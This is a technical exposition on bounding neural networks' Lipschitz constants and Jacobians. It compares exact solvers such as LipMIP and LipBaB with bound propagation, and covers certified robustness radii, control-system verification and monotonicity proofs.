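Standard software solves the programme by branch-and-bound. It first lets every 0-or-1 variable take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a linear programme that is fast to solve and whose optimum is an upper bound. It then splits on one variable at a time, setting it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. Any solution in which all these variables are 0 or 1 gives a lower bound, and the search ends when the two bounds meet.

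On the full square, Fast-Lip's ranges for the two gradient entries of the example network are [−1, 3] and [−3, 1]. With these ranges, the first linear programme gives a bound of 5. If the software then fixes the signs of the two entries, the norm becomes 2q, 2p, −2q or −2p, depending on the signs, and none of these can exceed 4. The norm equals 4 at the input (0.9, 0.2), so the search ends without splitting on any slope.

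The first linear programme, which Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP, is usually much further from the optimum. They tested it on the networks they used to measure the errors of sampling and CLEVER. Its bound was 39 per cent too high for the networks that distinguish ones from sevens and 362 per cent too high for those trained on synthetic data. The bounds from Fast-Lip, whose ranges LipMIP uses, were 63 and 388 per cent too high respectively. LipMIP took an average of 69 seconds to find the exact value for the first group and 39 seconds for the second. The standard deviations were almost as large as the averages, so the running time for any one network is hard to predict.

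### General position

LipMIP allows the slope s to be 0 or 1 when a pre-activation is exactly zero. If several neurons have kinks at the same point, LipMIP can therefore combine slopes that don't occur together on any linear piece. For 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), it returns 2 instead of the exact value, 1.

Jordan and Dimakis rule this out by requiring the network to be in general position. A network with d inputs is in general position if, for every set of k neurons, the inputs at which all k pre-activations are zero form a finite union of polytopes of dimension d − k. With two inputs, each neuron's kink must be a line, possibly with bends. Two kinks may cross only at isolated points, and no three may meet at the same point. The example network is not in general position, but LipMIP still returns the correct value of 4 for the full square.

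Networks built according to a rule can violate the condition systematically. For example, RecurJac's way of rewriting max-pooling always puts two kinks in the same place, so LipMIP's result may be only an upper bound.

Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) that Jordan and Dimakis's theorem on the Jacobian norm also requires the region to be convex, a condition that the proof uses but the statement omits. The omission doesn't matter here because balls and boxes are convex.

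### LipBaB: cutting up the input region

LipBaB also uses branch-and-bound, but each of its cases is a set of inputs bounded by flat faces. *LipBaB* describes the following procedure:

1. Find pre-activation bounds for the whole region and mark each neuron as active, inactive or undecided.
2. Bound every Jacobian entry with interval arithmetic, using the range [0, 1] for each undecided slope, and take the norm of the largest absolute values.
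3. Take the case with the highest bound and choose an undecided neuron in the first layer that has one. All earlier layers are linear on this case, so the neuron's pre-activation is a known linear function of the input.
4. Cut the case in two along the plane where this function is zero. A linear programme checks that each half contains inputs.
5. Check whether the cut has also decided other neurons, then bound both halves and return to step 3.

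The search ends when the case with the highest bound has no undecided neurons. The network is linear in that case, so the norm computed there is exact, and no other case can have a larger one.

On the full square, the first bound for the example network is 6, the same as RecurJac's. Cutting along x1 + x2 = 0 settles whether neuron a is active and lowers the bound to 4 in both halves. If the program continues with the half where a is active, it needs three more cuts, for b, c and d, to reach the piece with gradient (2, −2), whose norm is 4. By then it has created nine cases. A region with p linear pieces needs at most 2p − 1 cases, which would be 17 here. The program creates fewer because it never has to cut cases whose bounds are no higher than a value it has already found.

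The intervals make LipBaB's early bounds loose. On a network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons, the first bound, after 0.2 seconds, was 272.4. It fell to 55.3 after 24 seconds and reached the exact value, 39.1, after a minute. The check in step 4 has a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁷, so in rare cases the program can accept a set that contains no inputs and report a value above the true constant.

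### ExLipBaB: other activations, and runs that did not finish

LipMIP and LipBaB handle only ReLU networks. *ExLipBaB* extends LipBaB to any continuous activation made of linear pieces, including max-pooling and MaxMin. MaxMin takes two pre-activations and outputs the larger first and the smaller second. Networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants often use it, because ReLU limits what such networks can learn. For MaxMin, the program cuts a case along the boundary where the two pre-activations are equal, instead of where one pre-activation is zero, as it does for ReLU.

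The tests computed global constants in the Euclidean norm on a desktop processor, for networks trained on small tables of data:

| Data | Layer sizes | Time with ReLU | Time with MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | 21 s | 358 s |
| Wine quality | 11, 12, 12, 1 | 37 s | 2.4 s |
| Wine quality | 11, 24, 24, 1 | unfinished after 12 hours | 377 s |
| Bike sharing | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | 10.9 hours | unfinished after 24 hours |

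None of these networks has more than 48 hidden neurons. A run on the wine network took 37 seconds, but when the network's width was doubled, the run did not finish overnight. Size alone does not reliably predict run time, since MaxMin was 17 times slower than ReLU on the abalone data but 15 times faster on the small wine network. *ExLipBaB* suggests that more complex data lead to networks with more linear pieces.

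A smaller region helps because it meets fewer of those pieces. For the larger wine network with MaxMin, the results were:

| Range of each input | Time | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 5.1 s | 3.32 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 40 s | 3.61 |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 136 s | 4.12 |
| −1 to 1 | 365 s | 4.23 |
| unlimited | 377 s | 4.23 |

Reducing the range from ±1 to ±0.1 cut the time by a factor of about 70 but lowered the constant by only a fifth. An exact local constant may therefore be feasible to compute even for a network whose exact global constant would take too long.

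### Five cases with a known answer

Shi and colleagues compared their method with LipMIP and LipBaB on networks small enough that both solvers might finish. They generated random classification problems with ten classes, following Jordan and Dimakis, and trained each network on 7,000 examples. The fully connected networks take 16 inputs, and the convolutional ones take an 8 × 8 grid. For each constant, LipMIP had 1,000 seconds and LipBaB had about 60 seconds, while the bound-propagation method stopped branching after 60 seconds. Each result is for a ball around a single data point.

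An exact solver finished in five of the settings:

| Setting | Exact | RecurJac | Bound propagation, no branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, width 32 | 12.13 | 12.38 | 12.28 |
| 2 layers, width 32 | 15.42 | 15.45 | 16.00 |
| 4 layers, width 32 | 12.32 | 13.95 | 13.24 |
| 3 layers, width 64, radius 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 3 layers, width 64, radius 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 |

Width is the number of neurons per hidden layer. Without branching, the bound-propagation method's bounds were at most 7.5 per cent above the exact value, and RecurJac's were at most 13 per cent above it. In the last four settings, branching reduced the method's error to 0.7 per cent or less. With four layers, for example, this took 16 seconds, whereas LipMIP took 382 seconds to find the exact value. For the first network, the exact solver LipBaB took 2.9 seconds and bound propagation took 7.

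The errors are probably larger on harder networks. An exact solver finishes when few neurons are unstable, and linear bounds also have little error in that case. At radius 0.01, all the methods that compute local constants agreed, including LipBaB, which uses interval bounds. The five settings still help check the software, because a bound below the exact value would have revealed an error, and no bound fell below it.

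### Wider and deeper networks

The next table shows results for networks of increasing width. The fully connected networks have two hidden layers, and the convolutional ones have two convolutional layers. The numbers of neurons are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Network | Hidden neurons | LipMIP | LipBaB | RecurJac | Bound propagation, no branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 32 | 64 | 12.13 (exact) | 12.13 (exact) | 12.38 | 12.28 |
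| Width 64 | 128 | 102.64 | 30.59 | 20.25 | 17.45 |
| Width 128 | 256 | 456.89 | 73.71 | 47.23 | 35.66 |
| Convolutional, 8 filters | 416 | 57.88 | 15.34 | 9.02 | 8.41 |
| Convolutional, 16 filters | 832 | 628.91 | 36.40 | 38.19 | 30.28 |

In every row below the first, the two exact solvers ran out of time, so their entries are only upper bounds. These are also mostly the loosest bounds, since an exact solver can start with loose bounds and tighten them by splitting, but needs enough time to do so. Bound propagation took six to eight seconds on every network. Branching then lowered its bound from 17.45 to 16.30 at width 64 and from 35.66 to 28.69 at width 128.

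On the smallest convolutional network, with four filters and 208 hidden neurons, branching left the bound unchanged at 4.69 and added only 0.3 seconds to the run. Given its stopping rule, the method must have quickly run out of neurons to split. The bound of 4.69 is then the largest norm possible with free slopes, and may well be the true constant. LipMIP's bound on this network was still 9.54 after 1,000 seconds, possibly because looser pre-activation bounds left it with many more undecided neurons.

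Depth has a larger effect than width. All networks in this table have 32 neurons per hidden layer:

| Layers | LipMIP | LipBaB | RecurJac | No branching | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.42 (exact) | 15.42 (exact) | 15.45 | 16.00 | 15.42 |
| 4 | 12.32 (exact) | 13.74 | 13.95 | 13.24 | 12.36 |
| 8 | 18,938.35 | 963.83 | 195.16 | 35.64 | 30.32 |

With eight layers, RecurJac's bound is more than six times the 30.32 obtained with branching. The true constant can't exceed 30.32, so RecurJac's bound is too high by at least that factor. The gap between 30.32 and the true constant is unknown. The same branching method came within 0.3 per cent of the true constant at four layers, but by eight layers it was using its full minute and may have been far from finished.

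### Larger balls

For the three-layer network of width 64, Shi and colleagues also varied the radius of the ball:

| Radius | LipMIP | LipBaB | RecurJac | No branching | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 (exact) | 15.49 (exact) | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 (exact) | 17.13 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | 102.64 | 30.59 | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | 244.47 | 56.03 | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

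The row for 0.1 repeats the results for width 64 in the earlier table, which indicates that the tests of width used this radius.

LipMIP did not finish for the two larger balls, but if all the balls had the same centre, its exact value of 15.71 at radius 0.05 is a lower bound for both, because the constant cannot decrease as the radius grows. At radius 0.1 the constant then lies between 15.71 and 16.30, so the branched bound is at most 4 per cent too high. At radius 0.2 it lies between 15.71 and 32.70, so the bound there might be twice the true value.

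LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming, gave a tighter bound than that last one, 27.27 for the same network, and its bound holds for a ball of any size. Shi and colleagues note that local constants are not meant for very large balls.

### Why some bounds exceed the layer product

For the network of width 64, Shi and colleagues report a product of layer norms of 33.02. LipMIP's bound after 1,000 seconds was 102.64, about three times the product, which takes almost no time to compute. The mixed-integer programme doesn't use the product, so the solver's bound can exceed it. A user can compute both and keep the smaller.

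Other methods also exceed the product, which is harder to explain. With eight layers, the product was 180.87, but RecurJac returned 195.16 and LipBaB 963.83. At radius 0.2, even the bound-propagation method without branching returned 40.34, while the product was 33.02.

If the product uses ℓ∞ norms, this should be impossible. No slope exceeds 1, so interval arithmetic can't give a Jacobian entry a larger absolute value than the corresponding entry of |W_n|·…·|W_1|, where the bars denote entrywise absolute values. The ℓ∞ norm of this matrix is at most the product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms. RecurJac is never looser than interval arithmetic, and bound propagation is never looser than RecurJac if both start from the same slope ranges.

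The reported product probably uses other norms. Shi and colleagues follow Jordan and Dimakis's set-up and may have used the same product of Euclidean norms, multiplied by √d. This is also a sound bound for the ℓ∞ constant, and it can be much smaller than the product of ℓ∞ norms. In the example network, each layer has Euclidean norm √2, so the bound is (√2)³·√2 = 4, which is the exact constant and half the product of ℓ∞ norms.

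LipMIP's bound is also more than three times LipBaB's for the same network, so the choice of norm doesn't explain all of its excess. The ten outputs may contribute, because if the programme treats the choice of output as a variable, the range of each Jacobian entry must cover all ten. The first linear programme can then combine the largest entries of different outputs into a norm that no single output has.

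### A looser bound from tighter lines

The two-layer network presents the opposite puzzle, since RecurJac's 15.45 is lower than the 16.00 from bound propagation without branching.

Different pre-activation bounds could explain this in a deeper network, because Shi and colleagues ran RecurJac's original program in these tests. But the two-layer network has only one hidden layer if depth counts weight matrices, as it does for their other networks. That layer's pre-activations are linear functions of the input, so a simple formula gives their exact bounds, and both programs should label the same neurons as unstable.

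Both methods then also find the same exact range for each gradient entry over free slopes, because with one hidden layer J is a known weight in every product J·s. The only remaining relaxation is that of the absolute value, where bound propagation's chord lies on or below RecurJac's horizontal line. Bound propagation should therefore return at most 15.45.

The discrepancy probably comes from the programs or from how the experiment used them. The two calculations might differ in the exact region, in how they treat pre-activation bounds very close to zero, or in how the network was prepared. A misprint is also possible. Running RecurJac's rules inside the newer program, as Shi and colleagues did for larger image networks, would remove most of these differences. The discrepancy is only 4 per cent, but the errors that the small tests are meant to measure are about as large, so small differences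 between the two methods in these tables are weak evidence that one is better.

### Lower bounds for networks that no solver can finish

For the larger networks, the tables contain only upper bounds, so readers can tell which method is tighter but not how far its bound is from the exact value. Sampled gradient norms never exceed the true constant, so the largest one would provide a lower bound. The upper bound's error could then be no larger than the gap between the two.

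Nazarov and colleagues tested how close such samples come to LipMIP's exact values on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Besides uniform sampling, they tried an adaptive method that divides the region into boxes. It prioritizes boxes where it has found a large norm, where the norm varies widely, or where it has taken few samples. It periodically cuts the most promising box in half. The table gives the best of five runs.

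| Layer sizes | Samples | Uniform | Adaptive | Exact value or best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 8, 2 | 5,000 | 77.08 | 77.08 | 77.09 (exact) |
| 784, 8, 8, 2 | 10,000 | 79.02 | 79.02 | 79.25 (exact) |
| 784, 20, 20, 2 | 150,000 | 277.22 | 290.13 | 349.67 (exact) |
| 784, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 100,000 | 89.87 | 89.87 | 114.48 |
| 784, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 100,000 | 94.15 | 94.15 | 429.07 |

On the two smallest networks, sampling was almost exact. With 40 hidden neurons, it missed the constant by 17 to 21 per cent even with 150,000 samples, and LipMIP found the exact value in less time. In the last row, the true constant could be anywhere between 94.15 and 429.07. Nazarov and colleagues attribute this gap to the upper bound, which comes from LipSDP. But sampling can also be well off, as in the third row, and without an exact value there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from sampling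 and how much from LipSDP.

Sampling fails when the steepest piece of the network is small. A piece that extends over half the range of each of 16 inputs fills only 1/65,536 of the ball. *ExLipBaB* used a grid of five million points to start its search with a good lower bound, but with 11 inputs that is only about four values per input. The grid gave 1.677 for the smaller wine network with ReLU, where the exact constant is 1.74, but only 1.629 for the larger one with MaxMin, where the exact constant is 4.23.

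A directed search can find a better lower bound than random points, but gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm doesn't work in a ReLU network, because the norm is constant on each linear piece and its gradient there is zero. The search can instead use gradient ascent on the ratio of output change to input change between two inputs. This ratio is also a lower bound, and it varies as the inputs move.

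Adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that alter a classifier's decision, supply such pairs. If the margin at x0 is g(x0) and an attack brings it to zero with a change of size r, the margin's local constant is at least g(x0)/r on any ball that contains both inputs. In the example network, an attack that moves (0.9, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.3) proves that the constant is at least 0.4/0.1 = 4, which matches the upper bound. A failed attack gives no comparable information, because a better attack might have succeeded.

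The derivative that PyTorch returns at a kink can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, so a lower bound computed from it may be invalid. A random input almost never lands on a kink, but a grid point or a hand-picked input such as the origin can. A program can avoid the problem by discarding any input at which some pre-activation is zero or within rounding error of zero.

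## How large a network can the method handle?

Exact solvers can run out of time on networks with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Shi and colleagues ran bound propagation on image classifiers with up to about 94,000 hidden neurons. Besides MNIST, they used CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and TinyImageNet (larger photographs of 200 kinds). For each network, they bounded the local Lipschitz constant around each of the first 100 test images.

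| Network | Filters per convolutional layer | Hidden neurons | Inputs | Outputs | Jacobian entries to bound | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 40 | 784 | 10 | 8,040 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutions | 8, size 4 × 4 | 8,972 | 784 | 10 | 96,560 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutions | 32, size 3 × 3 | 54,144 | 3,072 | 10 | 569,600 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions | 32, size 3 × 3 | 94,208 | 3,072 | 10 | 970,240 | 29.8 |
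| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutions | 32, size 3 × 3 | 41,216 | 12,288 | 200 | 10.6 million | 95.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutions | 32, size 3 × 3 | 43,776 | 12,288 | 200 | 11.2 million | 137.0 |

The times are averages for runs without branching. The counts of neurons and Jacobian entries follow from the layer sizes, assuming full TinyImageNet images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each convolutional network also has a fully connected hidden layer, with 100 neurons for MNIST and 256 for the other datasets. The TinyImageNet networks have fewer neurons than the CIFAR-10 ones because their filters move two pixels at a time instead of one. Every run used one graphics processor (GPU), a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti for MNIST and a larger RTX A6000 for the other two datasets.

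### Convolutions without large matrices

In the smaller CIFAR-10 network, each neuron in the second convolutional layer has 288 incoming weights, from a 3 × 3 patch in each of the 32 preceding feature maps. The layer stores only 9,216 weights in total because it applies the same filters at every position. Written as an ordinary matrix, it has 25,088 rows and 28,800 columns. That is about 723 million entries, or 2.9 gigabytes at four bytes each, and 99 per cent of them are zero.

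Linear bound propagation doesn't need this matrix. It passes coefficients back through a convolution with a transposed convolution, which spreads each neuron's coefficient over the patch that the neuron sees. Ordinary training uses the same operation to compute gradients. In the backward graph, the chain-rule step J_{i+1}Δ_iW_i is itself a transposed convolution, so the final pass, which starts at the norm, uses an ordinary convolution to pass coefficients back through it. In the layer above, either operation takes 288 multiplications per neuron, compared with 28,800 for the full matrix.

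Shi and colleagues built partly on auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes bounds for PyTorch networks and already handled convolutions efficiently. The programs for LipMIP, LipSDP, LipBaB and RecurJac do not support convolutions, so to run them, Shi and colleagues converted the convolutional networks into equivalent fully connected ones. After this conversion, RecurJac could handle the MNIST network, but the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks were too large.

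### What makes the cost grow

The method needs a range for every entry of the matrices J_{n−1} to J_1. A fully connected network with m layers of n neurons and K outputs has about K·m·n such entries. Each entry has its own linear expression, which passes through up to m layers and takes n² multiplications per layer. The total is of order K·m²·n³ multiplications, K times as many as the forward bounds take.

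A GPU can do part of this work in parallel. It can process all the entries of one layer in a batch, including those for different outputs, but it has to finish one layer before it starts the next. Greater width therefore adds time only when a layer has more work than the GPU can do at once. In the tests on small networks, the running time stayed between 6.4 and 7.0 seconds as the width increased from 32 to 128 neurons, but rose from 2.3 to 22.1 seconds as the depth increased from two to eight layers.

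The number of outputs matters most on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The network with two convolutions has fewer hidden neurons than its CIFAR-10 counterpart but takes 8.5 times as long. With ten classes, it would have about 530,000 Jacobian entries to bound, slightly fewer than the CIFAR-10 network. A user who only needs to compare a few classes can therefore save much of the time by bounding only the rows of the Jacobian for those classes.

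Larger inputs require more computation. J_1 has one entry for every pair of input and output, so it grows with the input. A larger image also adds neurons to the convolutional layers, and doubling its height and width roughly quadruples the number in each layer.

Adding layers increases both the number of entries and the number of layers each expression must pass through. On CIFAR-10, two more convolutional layers raise the number of entries by 70 per cent and the time by 167 per cent. On TinyImageNet, they add only 5 per cent to the number of entries, because the later layers are small, but the time still rises by 44 per cent.

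### MNIST, where other programs can still compete

| Method | Fully connected: bound | Time | Convolutional: bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 3,257 | 0 s | 80,240 | 0 s |
| LipMIP | 14,219 | 121 s | none | – |
| LipBaB | 948 | 63 s | none | – |
| RecurJac | 1,091 | 0.2 s | 12,515 | 115 s |
| Bound propagation, no branching | 688 | 5.0 s | 5,473 | 8.2 s |

LipMIP and LipBaB ran out of time on the fully connected network, so their values are upper bounds. Neither returned a valid bound for the convolutional network. RecurJac took a fifth of a second on the small network, less than a twentieth of the time bound propagation needed. On the convolutional network, it took 14 times as long as bound propagation because its implementation had to work with convolutions expanded into matrices.

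RecurJac's average bounds were 1.6 and 2.3 times as high as those from bound propagation. The ratios hardly changed when Shi and colleagues trained each network from five random starting points. Branching then lowered the bound substantially only on the fully connected network.

### CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

The original RecurJac implementation could not run on the four larger networks, so Shi and colleagues re-implemented its relaxation in their own program. The last column gives RecurJac's bound divided by theirs.

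| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac's relaxation | Bound propagation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutions | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 11.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutions | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 5.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutions | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 28.5 |

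The same program produced both columns, so the ratio should mainly reflect the effect of the sloping lines. But it is a ratio of averages over 100 images, so a few images with very high bounds could dominate it.

The ratio grows with depth, as it did on the small networks. But bound propagation also deteriorates with depth, and adding two convolutional layers multiplies its bound by 56 on CIFAR-10 and by 5.5 on TinyImageNet. Some of that growth may come from a larger true Lipschitz constant in the deeper network, but we can't determine how much without exact values or lower bounds.

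Surprisingly, the bounds are lower on TinyImageNet, which has larger images. The filters' step size may be one reason. With a step of one pixel, each 3 × 3 filter covers most pixels in nine of its positions, while with a step of two it covers a pixel in 2.25 positions on average. The larger step gives each pixel fewer paths to the output along which its influence can add up.

Shi and colleagues do not state the radius of the balls in the image experiments. A local Lipschitz constant depends on its region, so the absolute values are hard to interpret and can't be compared with those in another paper. The ratios may also depend on the radius, as they did in the tests on small networks.

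### What a constant of 18,638 certifies

Suppose the smaller CIFAR-10 network scores the correct class at least 10 higher than any other, and its local constant is at most the average bound, 18,638. Two scores can move in opposite directions, so the gap between them can shrink at up to twice that rate, or 37,276. The prediction therefore cannot change if every input value changes by less than 10/37,276, or about 0.00027.

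A digital image usually stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. If the network's inputs run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. The certified radius is 7 per cent of that gap. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same when some pixels change by a single level, the smallest possible change. The table shows the same calculation for all six networks, with the same margin and scale.

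| Network | Bound | Certified radius | Radius in pixel levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 688 | 0.0073 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutions | 5,473 | 0.00091 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutions | 18,638 | 0.00027 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions | 1,049,448 | 0.0000048 | 0.001 |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutions | 4,557 | 0.0011 | 0.28 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutions | 25,096 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |

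With a margin of 10, certifying a change of one full pixel level requires a Lipschitz constant below 1,275, and only the fully connected MNIST network meets this requirement. The margin is an assumption, and doubling it would double every radius. Many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation before the first layer, which makes one level a larger step in the network's input, so the same radius covers a smaller fraction of a level.

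These figures could be too pessimistic, because a certificate for a radius of 0.00027 only needs a constant valid on a ball of that radius. If Shi and colleagues used much larger balls, more neurons were unstable than necessary, and recalculating the constant on the smaller ball could give a much lower value.

Bounding the difference between two scores directly can also help, especially if both scores depend on the input in the same way. For example, neurons c and d of the example network could be two class scores. On the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.8), b is inactive and the other three neurons are active, so c equals x1 + x2 − 1 and d equals x1 + x2. Each score has constant 2, and doubling this gives a bound of 4 on the constant of their difference. But c − d is always −1 in the ball, so its constant is actually 0 and the order of the scores can't change there.

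On the full square, each score has constant 2 and the difference has constant 4, so doubling gives the exact constant. The gain for a CIFAR-10 network would lie somewhere between these extremes, but Shi and colleagues do not report it. If the direct bound were half of 37,276, the certified radius would still be only 14 per cent of a level. The direct calculation takes no more computation, since an image with ten possible classes has nine rivals to check.

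The constants are also large because Shi and colleagues trained the networks in the ordinary way for 30 epochs, with nothing to keep the constants small. They leave training for better guarantees to future work.

### Where the method stops

Shi and colleagues say the method is still difficult to scale to networks such as a ResNet with tens of convolutional layers on ImageNet, because of both computing time and the tightness of the bounds. They add that verifiers in general have the same problem with deep networks.

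ImageNet classifiers commonly take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels and distinguish 1,000 classes, so J_1 alone would have about 150 million entries, compared with 11 million across all layers of the larger TinyImageNet network. Comparing only two classes would reduce J_1 to a single row, but the bound would still grow with depth. On CIFAR-10 it grew 56-fold with two more layers, so it is likely to be useless long before a network has tens of layers.

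*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2026) tackles depth with a different technique, replacing one large semidefinite programme with a compositional calculation.

### Software that bounds Jacobians

The method is available outside the original paper's code in auto_LiRPA, which has supported bounds on Jacobians and local Lipschitz constants since November 2022 and includes a worked example. auto_LiRPA can also bound a Jacobian–vector product, the rate at which the outputs change when the input moves in one fixed direction. This product has one entry per output, instead of the Jacobian's one per input–output pair.

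The library is widely used in verification. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT run on it, and LeCates and Wu name these as the top two programs in the last two editions of the field's annual competition. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, is a faster implementation in C++. Its supported operations include convolution and ReLU but not gradients or multiplication, so for now it is a tool for bounding outputs.

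Output bounds reach much larger models than the Jacobian bounds above. auto_LiRPA's *Examples* include a wide ResNet for ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, and a transformer that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The ResNet's certificates allow changes of one pixel level, and those for the CIFAR-10 models allow eight. Output bounds reach these larger models partly because the networks were trained with the bounds as part of their objective. Another reason is loss fusion, which bounds the training loss directly instead of a separate quantity for every class, and makes training about 50 times faster on datasets with many classes.

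The chain rule produces expressions that are harder to bound for a transformer than for a ReLU network. Attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and the derivative of such a product contains each factor multiplied by the derivative of the other. The softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, has a derivative that is itself a product of those weights. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN supports softmax and matrix multiplication and can represent transformers, so it can bound a transformer's output. Useful bounds on the Jacobian would also require tight linear bounds on all these additional products.

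### Jacobian bounds in control

Control engineers also need Jacobian bounds, usually for functions with far fewer inputs, to prove that a system settles into a resting state. They look for a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at rest and positive elsewhere. If V always decreases as the system moves, the system must come to rest.

The proof needs a Jacobian only if the model treats time as continuous. If the system moves in discrete steps, the verifier can compare V before and after a step, which only takes output bounds. If it moves continuously with velocity g(x), V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·g(x), and the verifier has to show that this product is negative. When V is a neural network, its gradient comes from a backward graph like the one for Lipschitz constants, but without the norm at the end, because the sign of each gradient entry matters.

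In their tutorial of May 2026, Li and colleagues show how to set up such a proof in α,β-CROWN. The decrease must hold wherever V(x) is at most some level ρ. This region can have any shape, but the verifier accepts only boxes, so they enclose the region in a box and use the verifier to prove that every x in the box satisfies either V(x) > ρ or ∇V(x)·g(x) < 0. If the bounds don't establish one of these conditions for a box, the verifier cuts it in half and checks each half.

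If the linear bound on a box is a·x + b, the program cuts the coordinate with the largest value of |a_i| times the box's width in that direction. This rule doesn't help with the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, because the final expression no longer contains x, so every a_i is zero and all coordinates tie. A program can still cut the longest side. For the product ∇V(x)·g(x), the a_i can be nonzero because the product depends on x through the velocity g(x).

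Before it attempts a proof, the program also uses gradient descent to search for a state where the condition fails. If it finds one, it doesn't need to compute bounds. The main limit is still the number of boxes, which grows quickly with the number of state variables.

Some control problems can avoid bounding the Jacobian over a region. In *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) plan the motion of robots whose dynamics may be modeled by a neural network. Their planner replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation around the intended path and needs a guaranteed limit on the error. For neural networks, they compute this limit from the Jacobian at the intended point and linear output bounds from a verifier.

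A single ReLU shows why this can work. At x = 0.5, its linear approximation is x itself. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU lies between the lines x and (x + 1)/2, so after subtracting x, the error lies between 0 and (1 − x)/2. The error is therefore at most 1, and it reaches 1 at x = −1. The calculation needs only the Jacobian at one point, which ordinary software computes immediately. Fang and colleagues report planning up to 67 times per second in tests on systems with up to 168 state variables.

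## How can Jacobian bounds prove that an output is monotonic in an input?

A Lipschitz constant depends only on the size of the Jacobian's entries, but their signs can show that an output is monotonic in an input. This means that raising the input, with all others fixed, either never lowers the output or never raises it. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. The bound-propagation method already computes a range for every Jacobian entry, so it can prove monotonicity without modification.

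### The sign test

Suppose the Jacobian entry for input x_j lies in [L, U] throughout a box. If x_j rises by t within the box while the other inputs stay fixed, the output changes by the integral of this entry along the path, which is at least L·t and at most U·t. If L is positive, the output strictly increases in x_j. If L is zero, the output never decreases but may stay flat, which is weak monotonicity. A negative U proves a strict decrease, and U = 0 proves that the output never increases.

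The path may run along a kink, but almost every nearby parallel path does not. Because the network is continuous, the bounds on the output's change along those paths also hold along the kink.

In the example network, neurons a, b and c are active for all x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.3, and only d is unstable. The entries of J_2 are 1 − s_d and 1 + s_d. Their sum is the gradient entry for x1, which is exactly 2, so raising x1 by 0.1 within this range always raises the output by 0.2. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives the gradient entry for x2, −2s_d, which lies between −2 and 0, so the output never increases as x2 increases. A test for strict monotonicity in x2 correctly fails, because the output is constant in x2 while x2 is negative.

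The result for x1 depends on tight forward bounds. Linear propagation shows that the pre-activation of c is 2x1 − 1, which is at least 0.2. Interval arithmetic only gives a lower bound of −0.2, which leaves c unstable. The entry for x1 is then 2s_c, which ranges over [0, 2], so the bounds no longer prove that the output is strictly increasing in x1.

Whether the bounds can prove monotonicity also depends on the backward relaxation. On the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0), linear propagation gives the range [0, 2] for the x1 entry of the Jacobian, which proves that the output never decreases there as x1 increases. RecurJac's range of [−1, 3] includes negative values, so it can't rule out a decrease.

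### What an inconclusive range leaves open

An output can be monotonic in an input even when the range computed for that gradient entry contains both signs. On the full square, the example network's output never increases as x2 increases, because the second gradient entry is zero or negative on all nine linear pieces. The method's range for this entry is still [−2.5, 1].

Tighter lines would not help, because free slopes allow the value 1 when a and c are active and b and d are inactive. No input produces this combination, because if a is positive and b is zero, the pre-activation of d, a − b, is positive and d must be active. Cutting the square into small enough boxes proves the property, since no box then permits this combination.

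A program can disprove monotonicity by finding two inputs that differ only in x_j and whose outputs are in the wrong order. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020) calls this a counterexample pair. The bounds can also disprove that the output is increasing in x_j by proving that it strictly decreases somewhere in the region.

### The income experiment

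Shi and colleagues applied the sign test to Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income. Their network had four layers, with 512 neurons in each hidden layer, and they trained it without encouraging monotonicity. For each of the first 100 people in the test set, they varied one feature over its full range in the data and kept the person's other features fixed. They counted the output as increasing only if the lower bound on the Jacobian entry for that feature was strictly positive.

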